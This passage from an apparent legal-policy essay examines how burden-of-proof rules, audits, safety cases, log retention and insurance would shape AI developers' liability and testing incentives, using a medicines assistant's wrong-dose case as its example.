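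Following a standard can have a more definite effect in Europe. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a system or model that conforms to an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements as far as the standard covers them. This presumption mainly helps developers with regulators. In a product liability claim, it could keep the claimant from using a breach of the Act to trigger a presumption of defect, but the claimant could still use the other triggers.

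### What the new audits could add

Outside auditors could make a developer's evidence more believable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

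The main benefit in court would be an outsider's record, made before anyone had a reason to dispute it. If an auditor confirmed in March that the company ran its medicines test on every update and acted on the results, a jury would have more reason to believe the company's account of an update in May. The audit would be evidence of the company's habits, but it would not show that staff ran the test on the May update or that the update was safe. Under the timetable, an auditor hired in December may also have few agreed internal standards to check against until the end of January.

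Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord behind these commitments does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The criticism is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is checking, or agreed to examine so little that a favourable report means almost nothing. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and state what they left out. A court could ask for the same information before giving a report any weight.

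Audits also go out of date. Desai praises a new scheme that retests AI agents every three months, which is frequent for auditing, but an assistant that changes every few weeks could be updated several times between tests. An unfavourable report would also help the claimant by showing that the company had known about a weakness.

### Safety cases

A developer could bring all this evidence together in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to write safety cases since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people.

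For the assistant, the main claim might be that the new version is no more likely than the old one to give a dangerous dose. The developer would list the claims this depends on and cite evidence for each. These might be that the medicines test resembles real questions, that the filter catches most wrong doses, and that staff would notice a rise within a week and could reverse the update within a day. In their 2024 paper *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe several kinds of argument for advanced AI, including that a system is unable to do the harm and that outside controls would prevent it. Assistants can get doses wrong, so this developer would have to rely mainly on its controls.

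A court can see which of the developer's claims turned out to be false. If the developer wrote that staff would notice the rise "within a week" and they took four weeks, the court can ask what reason the developer had for that claim. A false claim does not by itself prove carelessness, since the developer may have had good evidence for it at the time.

A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people responsible for it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for so long. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake about an assistant that had gone two years without a scandal. An independent reviewer can test each step of the developer's argument,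 but dangers that neither the developer nor the reviewer has thought of will still be missing from it.

### When the logs are missing

Much of this evidence exists only if the developer decided to keep it. *Acting with AI* proposes that whoever controls the logging should have to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, actions, approvals and permissions. Missing logs, or logs designed to record only what suits the company, could justify an adverse inference or a shift in the burden of proof.

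Holding missing evidence against the party that should have produced it is an old idea. In an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. The judge told the jury to assume the jewel was of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced it. But the American federal penalty for lost electronic records covers only deliberate destruction, so it would usually not apply to a developer that never kept the logs, or that routinely deleted them after 30 days, before anyone had complained. The proposal in *Acting with AI* would cover these developers too.

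If a user blames an illness on a conversation with an AI system and the developer can't produce the log, a court could penalise the developer in two very different ways. With an adverse inference, the court might assume that the log would have confirmed the user's account of the conversation, but the developer could still argue that the illness had another cause. If the court shifted the whole burden of proof, the developer might also have to disprove carelessness and causation, although the log would have revealed little about either. It is fairer to limit the penalty to what the missing log would have shown.

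Developers also need to know what to keep and for how long. The EU AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems keep their automatic logs for at least six months, but this does not cover most general chat assistants. Keeping everything would seriously intrude on users' privacy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. European data protection law also forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. A sensible rule might require developers to keep old model versions and monthly counts for years, but conversations for only a few months unless someone reports harm. A missing log should not count against the developer if the user deleted the conversation, or if the developer gave the model away and only the deployer who ran it could have kept the log.

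### Protecting trade secrets

Developers will object that a full rebuttal would reveal their secrets to competitors. Courts have long dealt with this problem. An American federal judge can limit access to a document to the other side's lawyers and approved experts, or order that an expert examine code only on an isolated computer at a place the company chooses. European courts have similar powers in product liability claims.

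Reruns need very little disclosure. The claimant's expert could supply the questions, watch the developer run them on both versions, and take away only the answers, so the model's parameters and training data would stay with the developer. The expert would still need the fingerprints to check that these were the right versions.

Other people's privacy is a harder problem, because the monthly comparison depends on conversations with users who are not part of the case. In November 2025, a judge hearing a copyright case by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A claim over one wrong dose would justify far less disclosure. The court could appoint a neutral expert to mark the sample of 5,000 conversations from each month and report only the totals.

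### The file for the wrong dose

A developer that wanted to be ready for the user's claim would keep something like this:

| Item | What it could rebut | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports divided by conversations about medicines | The anomaly | The developer may have chosen the method afterwards |
| Blind marking of conversations from both months | The anomaly | Needs stored conversations |
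| The user's conversation, run 1,000 times on each version | Causation | Must recreate the whole product |
| Every medicines test of the new version, with dates | Fault | May not resemble real questions |
| A dated record of the reports and the response | Fault | Matters only for harm after the warning signs |
| Tests of safer alternatives | Fault or defect | The old version was available |
| The safety case and the auditor's report | Fault | May be too general or out of date |

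The reruns would probably decide the case, because they use this user's own question and both sides can check them. If the old version gave the same wrong dose about as often, the update made no real difference to this user, and the rise from 200 reports to 320 is irrelevant. The user would then have to argue that both versions were defective or that the developer had been careless all along.

If only the new version gave the wrong dose, correcting the monthly totals would hardly help the developer. A negligence claim would then depend on the medicines test. If the developer had run a realistic test, found no problem and not ignored the reports, it could still win even though it bore the burden of proof. In a product liability claim, the test would help only if it showed that the assistant was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and the reruns would be strong evidence that it was not.

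## What a reversed burden does to developers' conduct

Developers decide what to test and record long before anyone sues, and their decision depends partly on who loses if evidence is missing. Under the ordinary burden of proof the claimant loses, so a developer can benefit from keeping poor records, whereas under a reversed burden it needs good records to win. Economists disagree about whether this makes developers more careful, and some lawyers fear it would make them less willing to look for harm.

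### Which side can prove its case more cheaply

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, ask which rule keeps the cost of lawsuits lowest. By "burden of proof" they mean the burden of production. In their model, both sides know what the evidence shows, and it settles the question once a court sees it. The party with the burden therefore produces the evidence only if it is favourable, and the other party produces nothing. If the question is whether a developer was careless, the claimant should have the burden when:

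P(careless) × claimant's cost of proof < P(careful) × developer's cost of proof

Suppose an anomaly follows a release and the chance that the developer was careless is 36 per cent, as in the earlier example where one careful release in ten showed an anomaly. The developer could prove its care for $200,000, while the claimant would need $600,000 to prove carelessness. Putting the burden on the claimant costs an average of 0.36 × $600,000 = $216,000 a case, and putting it on the developer costs 0.64 × $200,000 = $128,000. The developer should therefore bear the burden, even though most developers in this position were careful. If the claimant could prove carelessness for $300,000, the average cost of putting the burden on the claimant would fall to $108,000, and the claimant should bear it instead.

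Hay and Spier include the expense of searching for evidence in the cost of proof. A claimant who doesn't know which of a developer's files matter may demand all of them. This favours giving the burden to AI developers, who know where their test results are.

The rule that makes trials least expensive can still produce unjustified settlements. A developer that has to spend $200,000 to prove it took care will pay somewhat less than that to end a claim it would win, and claimants' lawyers can take advantage of this. Later claims over the same update cost less to defend, though, because the developer can reuse most of its evidence.

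### Whether developers would take more care

Hay and Spier find that who bears the burden of proof makes no difference to how careful people are under ideal conditions, where evidence is accurate and cheap compared with the stakes. Either way, careless developers always pay damages and careful ones never do.

Evidence about AI systems is rarely that good. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2022), in *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?*, change the model so that the party with the burden sometimes fails to prove a true case. Suppose a harmful update would lead to $10 million in claims. A test costing $300,000 reduces the chance of releasing one from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, so it prevents $600,000 of expected harm and is worth running. With a cost of $200,000 for proving care in court, their formulas give these expected costs:

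| Rule | Developer skips the test | Developer runs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof, claimants prove carelessness 80% of the time | $800,000 | $300,000 |
| Ordinary proof, claimants prove carelessness 20% of the time | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Reversed burden, careful developers always clear themselves | $1,000,000 | $308,000 |
| Reversed burden, careful developers clear themselves half the time | $1,000,000 | $508,000 |
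| Reversed burden, nobody can clear themselves | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |

When claimants must prove carelessness but rarely can, skipping the test is cheaper for the developer. Under a reversed burden, running it is always cheaper. As proof gets harder, ordinary negligence comes closer to no liability, and a reversed burden to strict liability.

This is the best economic argument for reversing the burden on AI developers, but it depends on careless developers being unable to fake their evidence. If they could pass as careful four times out of five, skipping the test would cost only $220,000 and would again be cheaper than running it. Guerra and colleagues expect the other side's cross-examination to limit such fraud. A claimant with no expert may be unable to expose it, so outside audits and dated records matter more under a reversed burden.

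Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, concludes the opposite, that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, putting the burden on the other party gives the first the strongest incentive to take care. One reason for this view is that careful people gain less from their care if they must pay to prove it. In the table this effect is only $8,000, because harmful updates are rare and proof is cheap compared with the claims. It would matter more for a developer facing many small claims that each needed separate evidence.

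### Useful products that developers might withdraw

The table leaves out the option of not releasing the update. Suppose the update would earn $400,000 before the cost of testing and claims. The developer would test and release it under ordinary proof, but not under a reversed burden that careful developers can satisfy only half the time. Even after testing, the update would have caused $400,000 of expected harm, so not releasing it would be a loss overall if users valued it at more than $300,000 above what they paid, and a gain if they valued it at less.

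*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) examines how strong the evidence against a defendant should have to be. Courts normally take what people did as given and ask whether the defendant probably did wrong, but Kaplow asks how the rule will affect what people do. Accepting weaker evidence deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones that a court might mistake for them. He would demand strong evidence where a rule could discourage a lot of useful activity and the harm is small and hard to deter. He would accept weak evidence where the harm is extreme, easy to deter and unlikely to be confused with anything useful.

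A reversed burden involves much the same trade-off that Kaplow describes, though he does not discuss who should produce the evidence. On his reasoning, the reversal is easier to justify when a developer left a hacking test connected to the internet than when a model gave the wrong dose of a medicine. Sealing a test environment is fairly easy, so the rule would discourage little except careless testing. But a rule about doses could discourage millions of useful answers about medicines.

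*A theory of legal presumptions* (2000) supports a similar compromise, based on the cost of lawsuits. In its model, strong presumptions for defendants prevent lawsuits but encourage people to neglect their duties, while strong presumptions for claimants discourage neglect but lead to more lawsuits. The best presumption in the model balances the cost of lawsuits against the harm from neglect.

### Why a developer might not look

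Companies already have reasons to avoid learning about the harm they cause. Wagner (1997) reported in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 per cent of the chemicals on the market. She blamed this partly on the rule that victims must prove causation. Manufacturers usually escaped liability if they did no research, and testing a product might produce the evidence that bankrupted them. Wagner (2024) argues in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that many corporations have reduced or postponed their liability by controlling the research.

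Ramakrishnan expects AI developers to face the same temptation. An internal study of a model's dangers can help a claimant prove causation. It can also prove that the developer knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. He thinks this is especially worrying for AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies that build it, and society depends on them to discover the risks. Strict liability would not solve the problem, since a finding that the model causes harm would then be enough to make the developer pay.

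A reversed burden removes part of this temptation. The developer can no longer win a case just because nobody knows what happened, so it has a reason to run tests and keep the results. But it has most reason to run tests it expects to pass, and it would still prefer not to discover that last month's update had hurt people who hadn't noticed. If each break-in that Anthropic found in its own records had led to a claim in which it had to disprove fault, its lawyers would have been much less willing to support the search.

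A statistical trigger also tempts the developer to keep the number of reports down, because the developer counts them. If the assistant's developer made the report button harder to find and half as many people used it, the bad month would show 160 reports instead of 320. That is below the normal 200, so no presumption would apply. The developer would also have a reason never to make reporting easier.

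### Duties to test and protected reports

Wagner's proposal would give manufacturers a reason to test their products. If a manufacturer had not done minimal safety testing, and someone suffered serious harm that its product might have caused after being exposed to it in normal or foreseeable use, courts would presume causation. The manufacturer could still try to show that the product was harmless. If it had done the minimal tests, the plaintiff would have to prove causation as usual. If it had done comprehensive tests with good results, it would be immune from suit. Wagner would give companies five to ten years' notice.

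The proposal distinguishes what science can't yet discover from what a company hasn't checked. This distinction suits AI well, because any developer can find out whether a model confuses two medicines, even if nobody can explain why it does. The trigger for reversing the burden would be a missing test, which is easier to establish than an abnormal rate and harder for the developer to manipulate.

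The immunity would be difficult to copy for AI. Like audits, tests go out of date when the model changes, and developers could train models to do well on a fixed set of questions. Wagner also recognises that early tests sometimes give false alarms, so a manufacturer with a worrying preliminary result would have to decide whether to test further. A developer that had completed the minimum required tests might well decide not to.

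Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that wrongfully causes harm and either fails to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose it or employs no independent investigators. These penalties would apply only after a successful lawsuit, so a developer would still pay nothing for harm that nobody noticed. He concludes that liability is not enough on its own, and that the law should require developers to investigate and let independent parties check that they do.

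Such a duty could require the pharmacists to mark a sample of the assistant's conversations blind every month, with an outsider choosing the sample. The court would then have a better trigger for reversing the burden than a count of complaints.

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator does not use these reports to punish them, except for accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Similar protected reporting for AI could let developers warn a regulator and each other about a new kind of failure without giving claimants an admission to use against them.

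The protection should cover the report but not the logs or test results behind it. Otherwise a developer could keep damaging evidence out of court by attaching it to a report. Because that evidence could still be used against the developer, protected reporting can't fully answer Ramakrishnan's worry. A legislature that reversed the burden would need both protected reporting, to make it safer for developers to share what they discover, and a duty to monitor, to make it harder for them to avoid looking.

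### What other fields suggest

The new European presumptions are only now taking effect, so their influence on AI developers' conduct can't yet be measured directly. A useful study would compare developers before and after the change, and inside and outside Europe, on how often they tested, how long they kept logs, how many incidents they reported and which products they withdrew.

Most of the evidence from medicine concerns liability in general, not the burden of proof. Kaplow cites two American studies from 2005 as signs that liability discourages useful activity. In one, Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 specialists in Pennsylvania during a malpractice insurance crisis. Of these, 93 per cent said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests, and 42 per cent said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years. Doctors angry about their premiums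 had a reason to exaggerate. The other study, by Kessler, Sage and Becker, compared states over time and found that reforms such as caps on damages increased the supply of doctors by 3.3 per cent after three years, a much smaller effect than the survey might suggest.

A closer parallel comes from China, where courts from 2002 required hospitals sued for malpractice to disprove both fault and causation. Under a law that took effect in 2010, patients generally had to prove fault again, but courts presumed it if the hospital had hidden or falsified records. Doctors had complained that the reversed burden made them order needless tests to protect themselves. An AI developer could similarly protect itself by filling answers with warnings or telling every user to see a doctor.

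Admitting mistakes does not necessarily attract more claims. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits (Kachalia et al., 2010). The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of the period, so the programme may not explain the whole drop.

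Liability can also affect victims' behaviour. A 1994 American law ended most claims against the makers of small aircraft once an aircraft was 18 years old. The economists Helland and Tabarrok found that aircraft became less likely to have an accident after passing that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Users of an AI assistant might check the doses it suggests less often if they knew the developer would have to pay for any harm, though few would think about the burden of proof when deciding whether to check.

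The evidence on record-keeping comes from road traffic in Europe. Guerra and colleagues report that presumptions of negligence led to widespread use of dashboard cameras and similar devices in some countries, encouraged by insurers' discounts. They give no figures, and the presumptions cannot be the whole explanation, because Italy has presumed drivers negligent since 1942, long before dashboard cameras were available. Cheap technology and lower premiums may have mattered more than the rule.

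### Developers close to insolvency

Under a reversed burden, a developer that could not pay for a disaster still has some reason to take care, as the earlier example of a $200 billion catastrophe showed. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's chief lawyer can argue for better testing because it might let the company escape liability, an argument that is not available under strict liability.

His other worry is that a developer might make what economists call a gamble for resurrection after a disaster but before judgment. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets expects to owe $8 billion. Its owners will lose everything if it behaves cautiously. If it rushes out a dangerous model that has a 20 per cent chance of earning $10 billion, they have a 20 per cent chance of keeping $7 billion, and any further harm costs them nothing.

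The temptation grows with the likelihood that the developer will have to pay for the first disaster, so a reversed burden of proof makes it stronger than the ordinary burden does. Ramakrishnan notes that a reckless release might also turn the jury against the developer in the first case, but that deters only a company that still hopes to win. A regulator with the power to stop the release would be more reliable than any rule about proof.

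### Small firms, open models and insurers

A reversed burden is harder on small firms because much of the cost of a good defence is fixed. Evidence that costs $200,000 would take up 20 per cent of a year's revenue for a firm that earns $1 million, but 0.02 per cent for one that earns $1 billion. Small firms may respond by building on a large developer's model and relying on its tests, which would help the large developers. Exempting small firms would be a mistake, since a wrong drug dose is just as harmful when a start-up's system recommends it. A legislature could instead publish a standard set of tests and let firms share the cost.

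The problem is different for open-weight developers, which publish their trained models for anyone to download and run. If someone uses such a model in a cyberattack, the developer has no log of it, and the victim may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that requiring victims to prove causation therefore rewards developers for choosing the riskier form of release, although under negligence a court could also find that choice careless.

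Reversing the burden on causation would be too harsh on open-weight developers. If an attacker could have used any of five open models, none of their developers could prove that its own model was not involved, and at least four might have to pay for harm they did not cause. Developers might then stop publishing models that independent researchers need for safety work. Reversing the burden only on fault would be fairer, because an open-weight developer can still produce the tests it ran before release. The EU directive avoids part of the problem by excluding free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

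Insurance could strengthen or weaken the incentive to test. In the earlier example, if careful developers clear themselves half the time, the expected cost of claims and proof is $208,000 for a developer that runs the test and $1 million for one that doesn't. An insurer that can check the records could set premiums to match these costs, and the $300,000 test would still be worth running. If the insurer can't tell which developers ran the test, it must charge them all the same premium, and a developer saves $300,000 by skipping the test.

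Insurers are used to checking sprinklers and driving records, but they have few past claims to help them judge an AI developer's tests. One faulty update can also injure people in many places at once, which makes the risk hard to spread across customers. Insurers may exclude AI harms or charge so much that only large developers can afford cover. They would be more willing to insure developers if the law specified which tests developers must run and which records count as a defence.
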